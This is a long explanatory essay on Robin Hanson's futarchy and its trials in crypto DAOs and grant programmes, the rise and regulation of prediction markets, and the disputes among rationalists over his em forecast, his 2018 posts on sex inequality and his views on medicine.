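Hanson wanted companies to test futarchy before any country adopted it, but cryptocurrency projects were the first to let markets make binding decisions. Many of these projects are DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations), whose members hold tokens somewhat like shares and whose software carries out decisions automatically. Most DAOs decide by voting, but turnout is low. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) cites an October 2024 proposal at AthenaDAO, a science-funding group, that drew six votes, from about 1.3 percent of token holders.

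Futarchy suits a DAO better than it suits a country. A DAO's token already has a market price, so nobody has to invent a welfare measure or wait twenty years for the results. People can trade anonymously, and software can move the money as soon as the market closes.

For most of the decade after Buterin's 2014 post, Ethereum's followers discussed futarchy designs but didn't use them. In a forum thread called *Practical Futarchy Setup*, one participant worried that someone would buy the right to make a proposal and use it for something dull that was sure to pass. Hanson recalls that he couldn't get anyone to try decision markets until about 2023, apart from a trial by Peter McCluskey during the 2008 presidential race.

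### How MetaDAO's markets work

The best-known trial is MetaDAO, which runs on Solana, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. According to its disclosure in Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, MetaDAO began in November 2023 by giving 10,000 of its META tokens to about a hundred people. It put another 990,000 in a treasury controlled solely by its decision markets.

When someone makes a proposal, MetaDAO opens a pass market and a fail market in the token. These work like Hanson's pair of markets for dismissing or keeping a CEO. A trader who deposits $100 can spend the full $100 in each market, because only one market's trades will stand.

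The software compares the average prices over the whole trading period. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a proposal to cut a token's rewards by 70 percent passes only if the average pass price is at least 3 percent above the average fail price, such as $1.03 against $1.00. A short burst of buying has little effect on these averages. Holding the pass price 20 percent too high for one hour of a three-day market raises its average by less than 0.3 percent.

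Each DAO can choose its own threshold, trading period and minimum amount of money in the markets. Alea Research points out that the system uses only the half of futarchy in which people bet on beliefs. Members don't vote on what to value, because the goal is always a higher token price.

### What the traders decided

MetaDAO's markets have handled at least 96 proposals from 14 organizations. In March 2024 traders approved destroying 970,000 of the treasury's tokens. That May they approved a pay plan for the founders, with a salary of $90,000 a year, plus up to 10 percent of all tokens if the project's value reached $5 billion.

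In February 2025 MetaDAO considered hiring Hanson as an adviser. CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser* reports that traders priced META higher with him than without him, so he got the job. His pay was 20.9 META over two years, worth about $24,000, though he said he was in it for "glory". That was 0.1 percent of the supply, so the total supply was worth about $24 million. If approval required a 3 percent higher price, traders would have had to expect hiring Hanson to add about $700,000 to that value. His fame might have been worth that much in publicity, regardless of the value of his advice, and the token price would reflect both.

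Other projects were slow to adopt the system. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model* describes the startup Sanctum as the first on Solana to adopt it fully. MetaDAO's co-founder, who goes by Proph3t, admitted underestimating how hard it would be for people to learn how futarchy works.

MetaDAO grew faster once it began selling tokens for new projects, whose treasuries were governed by decision markets from the start. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six such sales in the last three months of 2025, up from one in the previous quarter. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 to $3.6 million.

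The excitement faded in 2026. MetaDAO's token, META, reached $10.84 in October 2025 and was at $1.93 in early December 2026, according to DefiLlama's *MetaDAO (META) Price*. Fee income fell from $1.82 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $533,500 in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from ordinary token trading. The conditional markets brought in $170 that quarter.

### A liquidation and a buyout

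The most disputed decision concerned Ranger Finance, a trading service that raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026. Its token soon fell below the sale price of $0.80. SolanaFloor's *RNGR buyback proposal sparks debate* describes a proposal that month to spend $2 million of the treasury on buying back tokens. The founders called the proposal short-term thinking.

On March 3 some holders went further and proposed to liquidate the treasury, accusing the company of misstating its 2025 revenue. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets* reports that the proposal passed after three days of trading, and that $5.04 million was withdrawn from the treasury and trading pool to return to holders. Supporters said futarchy was meant to let investors recover money from a team that had let them down. The founder of another project complained that MetaDAO had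 only shifted the risk of being cheated from investors to founders.

Ranger closed in May. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that co-founder Barrett Williams said some employees and suppliers would go unpaid. He partly blamed the liquidation, but also said the company had only about two months of money left after the sale. Nobody can know whether it would have recovered. The decision did not directly account for the staff's losses, because a token price reflects only what holders expect to get. The rule also favors liquidation whenever a token trades for less than its share of the cash, which may happen often to young companies with little else that traders can value.

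A buyout in June 2026 shows how hard the prices can be to read. A group with about 65 percent of ZKFG's circulating tokens proposed to buy out the other holders at $0.15 per token. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take private* (2026) reports that traders exchanged $647,450 in the pass and fail markets. The pass price closed at $0.1614, about 4.5 percent above the fail price of $0.1545, and the proposal passed.

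But holders were promised only $0.15 per token if the vote passed, less than either price. Some traders may have expected the buyers to miss their seven-day deadline for putting up the money, which would have let the token keep trading. The buyers also had a reason to keep the pass price up, but there is no way to tell from the prices whether they did. In an earlier round, traders had approved a version that nobody could carry out, because its software instructions were invalid and it had no way to guarantee payment.

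### Does token futarchy need a gatekeeper?

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, posted on an Ethereum research forum in 2026, argues that traders alone cannot protect a group from bad proposals. A proposer may gain a great deal while each token holder loses a little, so too few people take the risk of trading against the proposal. The proposer can also leave out details that traders need, or promise work without being bound to do it. Someone might also threaten to harm the project if a proposal fails. Market prices would then correctly favor giving in, but a group that always gives in invites more threats.

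Someone therefore has to read proposals beforehand and reject those that are vague, unenforceable or coercive. But these reviewers could block their opponents' proposals and let their own through, so the group would again have to trust particular people.

A commenter replied that traders would punish such proposals by more than the direct loss. The commenter recalled someone who asked a DAO for a job it didn't need to fill. Approving the request might have cost the DAO 1 or 2 percent of its value, but the commenter would have valued the token 5 to 10 percent lower because approval would have shown that the group gave in to politics. The original poster answered that every proposal faces the same market test, so approving one doesn't make the next more likely. The commenter's argument is convincing for blatant cases but less so for vague proposals, because traders have to recognize a harmful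 proposal to punish it.

MetaDAO already has a gatekeeper, a small committee in which any three members can remove or cancel proposals. The company that directs the committee is also MetaDAO's only contractor, with a budget of up to $240,000 a month. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually. The argument is a serious one against crypto promoters who promise government without trusted officials, but a weaker one against Hanson's original design, which relied on courts to strike down improper proposals.

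### Choosing grants by market

Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, ran a more careful comparison in 2025. A play-money market and the network's Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens. The goal was to increase users' deposits in these projects on Optimism and related networks over 84 days. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people took part, not counting 4,122 suspected bots that the organizers removed.

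The market and the council agreed on two projects. Deposits in the market's five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market's choices included the two best performers and also the worst. The market forecast about $239 million in total growth for its five choices, but the actual figure was about $31 million. Its top choice, Rocket Pool, was forecast to attract $59 million but attracted nothing.

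One council member objected that the council had received little more than a list of names and that a random selection would have been a better comparison. The organizers replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

The trial also left out half of Hanson's method. The organizers asked only how much each project would grow if it received a grant, not how much it would grow without one, so a project already growing fast could win a grant that made no difference. A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, compared projects just above and below the cutoff. The grants appeared to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts allowed for how fast each project had been growing beforehand.

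In July 2025 the Uniswap Foundation, which supports a crypto exchange, used traders' forecasts to award a $100,000 grant. Traders forecast deposits at four lending services with and without the grant, and the service with the largest gap between the two forecasts got the money. Geer (2025), in *Case Study*, reports that 29 people traded a little over $70,000 and that the winner was Morpho, whose deposits were 11.8 percent above expectations.

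That figure tests only the forecast for Morpho with a grant, and the three losers' results can test only their forecasts without one. The gap between Morpho's two forecasts, which won it the grant, remains untested because nobody saw what Morpho would have done without the money. A foundation could learn more by repeating the contest many times and awarding some grants at random.

### Other trials

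*Futarchy in decentralized science* covers 13 DAOs that fund science and re-examines past proposals at one of them, VitaDAO. The researchers ran no markets. They used the actual result as each proposal's value if it passed and, in place of the missing outcome, chose a cautious figure for its value if it failed. They found that futarchy would have agreed with every decision, but this shows little because they already knew the votes and had chosen one side of each comparison themselves.

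The trial closest to Hanson's plan for government agencies was at a foreign government's health organization. In a post from about 2024, he wrote that this "shy" organization had been testing futarchy for about a year, but that he did not have permission to say more.

FutureSearch's 2026 forecasts about dismissing CEOs, which came from AI instead of traders, also covered earnings per share in 2029. Each run cost about $30. The forecasts put earnings lower after a dismissal at all eight companies, though the difference at Tesla was almost zero. But they put Tesla's share price at $430 if Elon Musk stayed and $320 if the board replaced him.

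FutureSearch ran the forecasts again, and the same option came out ahead in 15 of 16 cases. The company treats this consistency as a reason to trust the forecasts, but both runs could share the same error. The wording also matters, since an earlier version that named willing successors had found gains from replacing several of the CEOs. In 2029, anyone checking the forecasts will see earnings only under the choice each board made.

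The forecasts also have a problem that Hanson noticed in his own design. A board that keeps its CEO today can dismiss him next month, so the forecast for keeping him partly reflects a possible later dismissal, and the gap between it and the forecast for dismissing him now looks too small. Hanson suggests first holding a decision market on whether to promise not to reconsider for a long time if the proposal fails. With that promise in force, the gap would reflect the full difference between the two choices.

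### From *Science* to sports betting

While these trials stayed small, ordinary prediction markets became an industry. The economists who signed the 2008 statement in *Science* had wanted regulators to relax restrictions on such markets because the markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making" (Asterisk, 2026).

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, together handled about $24 billion of trading in April 2026, up from under $5 billion a month seven months earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Legal American sportsbooks took about $14 billion a month in bets in 2025, but the totals aren't quite comparable because Pew counts every contract at its full $1 value. Someone who spends $5 on 100 contracts at 5 cents adds $100 to Pew's total.

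Between July 2024 and April 2026, sports accounted for 80 percent of trading on Kalshi and 39 percent on Polymarket. Politics made up 4 percent on Kalshi and 32 percent on Polymarket.

A writer for Asterisk reviewed about 194,000 markets and found 6,797 that might help someone make a decision. Trading in these markets was about $466 million a month, below its peak around the 2024 election, and their accuracy had not improved since early 2025. Questions about wars did well, and news organizations increasingly quoted the prices.

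Health questions did badly. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID averaged only $8,000 each, and one gave a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass a level they passed a week later. No hospital system or government agency seems to have used the prices. The writer runs FutureSearch, whose forecasts compete with these markets, but the sorting matches the exchanges' own volumes.

### Insiders and new rules

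In April 2026 the US Justice Department charged a soldier who had helped plan the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors allege that the soldier used classified information to bet $33,000 on the raid and made about $400,000. The same week, Kalshi fined and suspended three federal candidates for betting on their own races. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* that both exchanges now bar politicians from betting on their own campaigns, athletes on their own leagues and employees on contracts about their employers.

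Hanson thinks barring insiders defeats the purpose of prediction markets. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg, because insiders make prices more accurate. As for those who lose to insiders, he repeats the poker players' rule that if you can't spot the fool at the table, it's you. He accepts that organizations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but he doesn't think everyone else should have to help them. He argues that a law stopping government employees from betting should, by the same logic, also stop them from talking to reporters.

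The comparison with reporters doesn't help the soldier's case, since he could also face prosecution for telling a journalist about a secret raid. In this case, a more accurate price could also have warned the enemy. Senators had raised a similar fear about the Pentagon's project in 2003. Hanson doesn't dispute that the bet put the operation at risk.

His case is stronger for decision markets. Insider trading is one of his remedies for decision selection bias, so a rule against employees trading in markets about their employers would exclude the traders he most needs. But the Uniswap Foundation, which supports such markets, listed insiders' influence among the problems with its trial and wants to reduce it.

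Regulation of prediction markets remains inconsistent. Senator Elissa Slotkin has co-sponsored a bill to bar government employees from trading on them. In *Prediction markets for the future*, written for the libertarian Reason Foundation, Rich (2026) warns that conflicting state and federal rules could limit the markets' reach. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, oversees Polymarket's American exchange and Kalshi, but not Polymarket's international exchange. The international exchange handled $9 billion in April 2026, compared with $1.3 billion on the American one, and Americans can get around the block on it by disguising their location.

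Some bettors have tried to manipulate how a contract is settled rather than its price. One Polymarket contract depended on maps by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the deadline, its map wrongly showed Russia in control of a Ukrainian town, and the contract paid out. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Servan-Schreiber also mentions tampering with temperature readings and threats to journalists. The officials who calculated a futarchy's welfare score would face similar pressure, with far more money at stake.

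### Second thoughts

In January 2026 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that prediction markets had become a cover for gambling, and added, "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad." His excuse was that in 2021 he couldn't have imagined a government keeping its limits on sports betting but exempting prediction markets.

He had also expected good prices to transform society, but now that he had them he didn't "feel revolutionized". He trusted the prices, including one that gave Iran's supreme leader a 20 percent chance of losing power by the end of the month. But most news reports left them out, and perhaps few officials would act differently if the chance were 40 percent. He also suspected that the exchanges asked the wrong questions. The questions people care about most, such as whether looser building rules lower rents, often concern a policy's effects or take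 years to settle.

Justin Wolfers, another economist who had argued for freeing prediction markets, begins *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026) with a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 betting on the words the president would say. Wolfers warns that if people suspect they are trading against someone like that, they will stop trading and the market may fail. This is the main weakness in Hanson's defense of insiders, unless a sponsor pays other people to keep trading.

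Wolfers still thinks the markets forecast the 2024 election better than the polls did. But he estimates that about 90 percent of the money is now on sports, and calls the markets a "backdoor sportsbook". As a teenager he worked for bookmakers in Australia, where he placed a $5 bet for a coworker who didn't gamble. Six months later the man was betting thousands a race and stealing from his family. Wolfers doesn't claim to know the right policy, but he says the country never properly debated it.

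Play money would prevent that kind of ruin. Allyn (2026), in *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show*, reports that Meta is planning a play-money app. But Optimism's play-money trial produced inflated forecasts, and its organizers thought this might be because traders had nothing to lose.

Hanson's colleague Alex Tabarrok, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, drew a more hopeful conclusion in July 2026. He wanted people to move on from prediction markets to decision markets, and used the Maine Senate race to show why. After a new scandal, the chance that the Democrat Graham Platner would drop out rose from 9 to 96 percent, and the Democrats' chance of winning rose from 54 to 63 percent. If the first increase caused the second, the Democrats' chance of winning was 9 ÷ 0.87, or about 10 points, higher without him than with him, at about 63 percent instead of 53.

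This works only if the scandal affected the race solely through his departure. Tabarrok acknowledged the assumption and argued that conditional contracts would give the two estimates directly, and would have done so before the scandal, when the party could have made more use of them. He thought the world was still decades behind Hanson's idea.

Finding anyone who wants the answer may be the harder problem. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that Metaculus tried conditional questions, but the people they were meant for never adopted them.

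### Where Hanson expects futarchy to spread

In *Futarchy Futurism*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks what would follow if futarchy worked, as he did with ems. He expects it to spread gradually, because people will trust it only after seeing it succeed at something close to their own work, and because each new use will need its own details worked out.

Hanson's guesses about where futarchy will start depend on which factor he considers. Advice is most useful in large organizations where pride or politics distorts decisions, which suggests governments and charities. But the owners of private companies have the power and the motive to adopt futarchy. Organizations with a public share or token price have a simple measure of success that is hard to falsify, and others could begin with repeated decisions that soon show results, such as hiring. Small, secretive groups are poor candidates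 because an insider who traded would be easy to identify.

He also expects resistance wherever managers see a decision as part of their status, and thinks funding is promising because bosses have never fully controlled it. The trials so far fit his view of funding, since MetaDAO, Optimism and Uniswap all combined a token economy with decisions about money. They provide little evidence about governments, where he thinks the gains could be largest but people agree least on what to measure.

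Hanson predicts that if futarchy became as common as cost accounting, organizations would grow larger, because better decisions would remove some of the disadvantages of size. There might be bigger alliances of nations, or even a world government. People would win less prestige by arguing about facts, which markets would settle, and more by arguing about goals. In his most dramatic scenario, a government covering much of the world ties futarchy to a few sacred long-term goals, which prevents civilization from collapsing.

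One reader objected that a goal such as stopping global warming is only a means to other things people want, so markets should judge whether it achieves those things. Another pointed out that big organizations would get better advice than small ones, because more people would trade on their decisions. Futarchy might then lead to fewer and more similar organizations, although Hanson worries that cultures are becoming too alike.

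## Why rationalists divide over Hanson

The evidence on why rationalists disagree about Hanson comes from bloggers, reviewers and commenters, not from a survey. It can show why particular people did or didn't find him convincing, but not how many others agreed with them.

Some of the best-informed readers accept part of Hanson's work and doubt the rest. Peter McCluskey tried out decision markets during the 2008 presidential race and thought *The Age of Em* valuable, but he doubted that ems could work for centuries of their own time before anyone built an AI from scratch. Scott Alexander promoted prediction markets for years and highly recommended the book, but he expected other kinds of AI to arrive before ems. He also proposed a fix for what he called a fatal flaw in conditional markets. Readers who accepted the em forecast but rejected futarchy are harder to name.

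Hanson brought the same manner and way of thinking to futarchy and the age of em, so a general like or dislike of him can't explain why McCluskey and Alexander agreed with one idea more than the other.

### Absurd conclusions, reasonable steps

Alexander opened his review by saying that some people are "destined to become adjectives", as David Hume became "Humean", and that Hanson was more like himself than anyone else Alexander knew. He cited Caplan, who said that when a typical economist describes his latest research, he thinks "Eh, maybe" and forgets it, but when Hanson does, he thinks "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years. Alexander said he had his own first "No way!" reaction around 2008, and that Hanson had since influenced his thinking more than almost any other writer.

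Both men keep thinking about Hanson's arguments, without saying they agree, because each step looks reasonable while the conclusion looks absurd. Alexander gives the example of retirement among ems, who earn too little to save much. A thousand copies of one em could each save $10 and agree that on retirement day one of them, picked at random, will retire on the pooled $10,000 and the rest will end. Pooling money and drawing lots are familiar practices, and only the copying makes this plan strange. Alexander called such solutions psychopathic, but he said he really liked the book.

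Hanson's reliance on textbook economics also gives readers something to check. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan wrote that Malthus's model of wages had failed for centuries to describe humans but would finally work once people could copy minds like software. Alexander compared the book with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, where humans live on the edge of a posthuman economy they can't understand. Stross left that economy mostly unexplained, and Alexander thought Hanson had shown how every part of such an economy might work.

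Hanson's willingness to bet appeals to the same readers. According to Econlib, the economists who have lunch together at George Mason follow a rule of "bet or change your mind" and think less of anyone who breaks it. Hanson has followed the rule, and he lost his bet about the revenue of OpenAI's language models.

Betting helps explain why some people accept futarchy more readily than the age of em. Someone who uses bets to discipline opinions already treats a price as information, which is the first step toward futarchy. A bet can do much less for a forecast about the next hundred years, because most of the people who might take it will be dead before anyone can settle it.

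Hanson and the rationalists also share an interest in bias, though they draw different lessons from it. In a talk that Econlib summarized, he urged people to work on overcoming bias before joining any other cause. He argued that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think, so you should first reduce the chance that you are wrong. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences for a similar reason.

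In the post "Don't Be 'Rationalist'", Hanson argued that people have a limited capacity for rationality and must choose where to use it, so they shouldn't present themselves as rational in general. Alexander disagreed in the Slate Star Codex post *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014). This difference may affect how people see futarchy, because people who think training can make others reason well have less need for a market that gets good answers out of biased people. That is an inference, and critics such as Moldbug and Dynomight gave other reasons for their objections.

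### Describing without condemning

Alexander was less comfortable with Hanson's calm. He described the book's style as a "professorial monotone" that hardly changes from the cooling pipes of em cities to the love lives of their inhabitants. He thought most people who claim to welcome whatever values their descendants adopt are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own, and he gave Hanson credit for imagining a future whose values would upset even broad-minded readers. But he wasn't sure Hanson deserved credit for not being upset by them.

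Nikola Danaylov (2016), who interviewed Hanson for his Singularity Weblog, called *The Age of Em* the "best worst book" he had read in a long while. He admired the writing, and he wrote that Hanson could say horrendous things with a smile and remain likable. But he thought the book presented a utopia of efficiency without asking what efficiency is for.

Caplan thought Hanson's wording was part of the problem. He asked how Hanson expected readers to react when told that robots would sideline ordinary humans, who would earn nothing, and that most people would live at subsistence level. Caplan argued that, in plain English, the same forecast is very bright for biological humans, who would become immensely rich. He also accused Hanson of "sweet grapes", meaning that Hanson tries to persuade readers they will like the future once they have it, while neglecting the humans they care about.

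Danaylov's complaint is unfair to the extent that it treats a forecast as a recommendation, but Hanson does more than forecast. He advises readers who dislike the em world to look at it first from its residents' point of view, and he suggests that most ems would find their lives worth living. People can therefore reasonably ask whether he thinks the em world would be good.

Distaste for the em world can't be a reason to reject futarchy, because futarchy leaves the choice of goals to voters. It is also a poor explanation for doubts that ems will arrive. Alexander was horrified by where an em economy might lead, but he still recommended *The Age of Em*. He doubted its forecast because he thought copying biology was the harder route to intelligent machines.

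Attitudes to markets are more complicated, because futarchy and the em forecast depend on markets in different ways. Futarchy requires accurate prices, even when there are few traders or rich people want a particular law. The em forecast requires only strong competition, which someone can expect without liking it. Alexander trusts prices as forecasts but fears that competition might strip people of everything but work. That fear gives him a reason to take the em scenario seriously, even if he would like to prevent it.

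### Too much detail and too little reply

Caplan praised Hanson as one of his favorite minds, but in the same post he complained of "overconfident claims that range from speculative to insane". He also thought the book read like a diary and would be hard to follow for anyone who didn't already know Hanson's ideas.

Alexander noticed a pattern in the confident passages that made him wonder whether Hanson was joking. Hanson makes a sweeping statement about something that sounds impossible to measure, cites a study that measured it, and then draws out every consequence. For example, he cites research in which mental fatigue lowers a worker's performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, while rest restores about 1 percent a minute. An hour of work lowers performance by about 6 percent and six minutes of rest restores it, so breaks should take up about a tenth of the day. From this Hanson concludes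 that many em tasks will last about an hour, and so will many of the short-lived copies who do them.

The studies may be sound, but an employer who can replace a tired em with a fresh copy might settle on twenty minutes or three hours, depending on how long each copy takes to pick up the work. Alexander also pointed to two pages on how people might swear in the far future. He acknowledged that Hanson claims no certainty and states modest odds at the start. Nothing in the tone of the later chapters would remind a reader of those odds.

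This complaint fits the mixed opinions of Hanson better than most complaints do. Futarchy also has many details, but they are parts of a design, and if a trial shows that two weeks is too long a period for averaging prices, someone can change the rule. People can therefore support a trial without believing that Hanson has the details right. The details of the em book are predictions, and each doubtful one counts against him as a forecaster.

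Some of his critics also thought he answered them too briefly. Dynomight complained that Hanson, in his first reply, called the argument about conditional markets wrong without identifying a mistake. Dynomight also objected that he went through at least four sets of assumptions, with an informal argument for each, and never made clear which set he considered realistic. Dynomight still wanted people to run more conditional markets and read them with caution.

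Alexander had a similar complaint about the book's treatment of AI. Hanson gave one sentence to the possibility that more money would speed up AI research, saying that extra funding usually brings much less than a proportional increase in progress. The paper he cited was about government spending on agricultural research. Alexander was also "a little bit offended" that the one idea Hanson dismissed as too weird was an AI that rapidly improves itself.

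Hanson readily argues with his critics. He answered more than thirty objections in each of his main papers on betting markets, replied repeatedly to Caplan, and debated Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Caplan in public. When a writer for The Politic asked to spend a week with him, he agreed within eleven minutes, on the grounds that the visitor would learn more if they argued.

In a podcast interview, *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (Greenberg, 2023), Hanson offered a possible reason for his short replies. He said that he had worked through many objections to futarchy in detail, and that doing so again rarely changes whether anyone supports it. That may be true of casual listeners, but the people who argue about trick coins on LessWrong do so because the details matter to them, and several of them defended futarchy there by proposing better rules for it. Hanson's replies on ems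 and on futarchy drew the same complaint about brevity, so brevity doesn't explain why someone would prefer one idea to the other.

### The 2018 posts on sex and inequality

The wider public knows Hanson better for a blog post than for either proposal. On April 26, 2018, shortly after murders in Toronto drew attention to "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, he published *Two Types of Envy* on Overcoming Bias. He had long wondered why most complaints about inequality concern income differences between families in one country, which he considered the smallest of at least seven kinds of inequality.

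He then wrote that people with little access to sex might plausibly suffer about as much as people with low incomes. He added that they might similarly hope to gain by organizing, lobbying for redistribution and "at least implicitly" threatening violence. Caplan quotes the passage in Bet On It's *Income, Sex, and Moral Equivalence*.

Three days later Slate ran the headline "Is Robin Hanson America's Creepiest Economist?", and on May 4 it published an interview that called him "the Sex Redistribution Professor". Econlib (2018) called that title misleading, because Hanson had not advocated redistributing sex. In *Own Troll*, a sharper criticism on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher John Holbo (2018) read the post as a weak attempt to trap people who favor redistribution. He argued that people can easily explain why they support taxing the rich but oppose forcing anyone to have sex, and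 that forced redistribution of sex driven by envy sounds like rape.

Hanson answered in *Responses to Sex Inequality Critics* that he hadn't suggested giving men a right to sex or taking any right from women. He wrote that he was interested in sex inequality in general, not in the problems or agendas of the "tiny 'incel community'". But in *Comparing Income & Sex Redistribution*, on Overcoming Bias, he acknowledged that his first post had discussed incels, including the few who used violence, and had mentioned some specific policies. He can fairly object that critics turned a question into a proposal, but he chose to ask it in the week of the murders and compared the incels' grievance with that of the poor, so the reaction was hardly surprising.

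Some readers did take up the question itself. The columnist Ross Douthat discussed it in the New York Times. Clifford, in *Issue #13* of his newsletter, thought most contributions added little but outrage, and named a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as an exception. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan later presented Hanson in *The Right to Sex* as an opponent of redistributing wealth who was accusing progressives of hypocrisy. Hanson replied that he had neither supported nor opposed redistribution, and had only noted how little overlap there is between the people who care about each kind of inequality.

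### Does medicine work?

The 2024 argument about medicine took place among people who knew Hanson's work well. In April, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Hanson "more or less believes medicine doesn't work". He had put off responding for fifteen years because he didn't want to use a popular blog to attack "one contrarian who nobody else listens to", but then he learned that Caplan also took the view seriously.

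Hanson had relied mainly on large experiments comparing people who had free or cheaper health care with people who didn't. In the RAND experiment, which began in the 1970s, the people with cheaper care used 30 to 40 percent more of it and were no healthier by nearly every measure. Experiments in Oregon and in the Indian state of Karnataka also found no clear improvement in physical health.

Alexander answered that the experiments were too weak to settle the question. In Oregon, free insurance raised the share of people on diabetes drugs from about 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The drugs lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about one point, so treating another 5 percent of the group would lower the group's average by only 0.05. The study couldn't reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.1, so it would probably have missed the effect even if the drugs worked as doctors believe. He also pointed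 out that the share of patients who die within a month of a heart attack fell from 20 percent in 1995 to 12.4 percent in 2015.

In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson objected that he doubted only marginal medicine, the extra care people get when they spend more. He had once written an article called "Cut Medicine in Half", and he would have proposed cutting all of it if he thought it was all useless. His 2018 book with Kevin Simler, *The Elephant in the Brain*, describes modern medicine as often very effective.

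Alexander apologized for misunderstanding Hanson in Astral Codex Ten's *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, but he also quoted older passages by Hanson to explain his mistake. In one, Hanson asked whether antibiotics dramatically reduced deaths from key diseases and answered, "Well, not much actually." In another, he said that economists who wanted to sort good treatments from bad before cutting anything were like a monkey that gets caught because it won't let go of a nut. Alexander thought that if so many readers had misunderstood Hanson for so long, they weren't entirely to blame.

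Alexander then asked what Hanson would have him do about his four-month-old son, whose misshapen head a specialist wanted to correct with a $300 helmet. Hanson's general answer, in *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* on Overcoming Bias, was a list of questions for patients, such as how strongly the doctor recommends a treatment and whether they would pay for it themselves. By the second test, Alexander should buy the helmet, because he valued a normal head at $30,000, which made even a 1 percent chance of success worth $300.

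On May 10, in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Alexander called this "a pretty reasonable position, not too far away from mine", but he still disagreed about the insurance studies.

The arguments over sex, medicine and coins all went much the same way. Critics attacked a sweeping claim, and Hanson replied that he had made a narrower one. Readers may take him for a crank if they meet the sweeping version first, or find him careful if they wait for the narrower one. This probably explains some of the disagreement about him as a thinker, but not why anyone would accept only one of his proposals.

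There is little sign that either side dispute changed how people read futarchy or the em forecast. The main reviews of *The Age of Em* appeared in 2016, before both disputes. MetaDAO's traders approved Hanson as an adviser in 2025, and the arguments on LessWrong that year were about causation and refunds. The clearest spillover is a comment on Astral Codex Ten, in which a reader dismissed Hanson's view of medicine partly by citing his old thought experiment about rape. His reputation may also have kept some people from reading him at all, which the reviews would not show.

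### Hanson's explanations

Hanson explains resistance to his ideas by the hidden motives that he and Simler describe in *The Elephant in the Brain*. They argue that people go to doctors partly to show that they care about one another, to school largely to show that they are clever and conscientious, and into politics to show loyalty to their side. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that organizations seldom agree to try decision markets, on which futarchy relies, because their decisions are "usually quite political".

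Hanson gave Greenberg the example of a university department hiring someone. Officially it wants the best scholar, and a market on how each candidate would perform might favor George. But the committee would rather work with Sally. Once there is a market price, the committee has to give up Sally or explain why it chose her, so it has a good reason not to want the market.

Hanson told Greenberg that futarchy's biggest weakness may be that it makes hypocrisy harder. Suppose voters elect a mayor who promises to reduce prostitution, though many of them don't want a crackdown. The mayor does little, and most people are content. Under futarchy, politicians who made that promise would have to include prostitution in the welfare measure, and traders would then approve policies that actually reduced it. The police would arrest people, and voters who never wanted this would blame the system. Greenberg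 doubted that people would oppose futarchy in advance for this reason. Hanson answered that they might instead conclude that a trial had gone badly.

Hanson believes that people would rather fight the other side than improve society, and that reforms favoring neither left nor right therefore bore them. Greenberg objected that many people sincerely think their own side would govern better.

If people pretend to want one thing and actually want another, Hanson says, reformers need institutions that give them more of what they really want while letting them go on pretending. This counts against his own proposal, because futarchy would give people more of what they claim to want and make the pretense harder to keep up.

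Many readers dislike this way of explaining behavior. One commenter on Alexander's medicine post argued that if social pressure dictates what people do, it presumably dictates Hanson's opinions too, so nobody has a reason to listen to him. Hanson's theory doesn't have to go that far, since a person can care about status and still be right. A reply on Overcoming Bias, apparently by Hanson, argues that ignorance isn't a sufficient explanation for overspending on medicine, because ignorance that lasts for generations, in many countries and despite attempts to correct it, needs an explanation of its own.

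Hidden motives may well explain why universities and companies haven't adopted decision markets, but they don't explain well why rationalists reject futarchy. A blogger who worries about trick coins has no position on a committee to protect. Hanson also answered such critics by explaining when to set prices and when to leave decisions to chance, which would have been unnecessary if only motives mattered.

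Hanson has a separate explanation for the rationalists. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he recalls that the movement began near his blog with idealistic young people who tried to adopt rational methods. He says they came to trust that their leaders "had in fact achieved unusual rationality", and so accepted contrarian conclusions that he considers not especially rational. A reader asked whether he had anything in particular in mind. An obvious guess is Yudkowsky's view that one AI project could suddenly overtake the world.

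If the guess is right, this explanation fits the mixed opinions better than hidden motives do. People who took their expectations about AI from Yudkowsky would doubt that ems could come first, but could still use prediction markets without contradiction. But Alexander gave his own reasons for expecting other AI first. AI agents already do some of the work Hanson expected ems to do, such as writing software, so a reader in 2026 can doubt that ems will come first without trusting anyone to be unusually rational.
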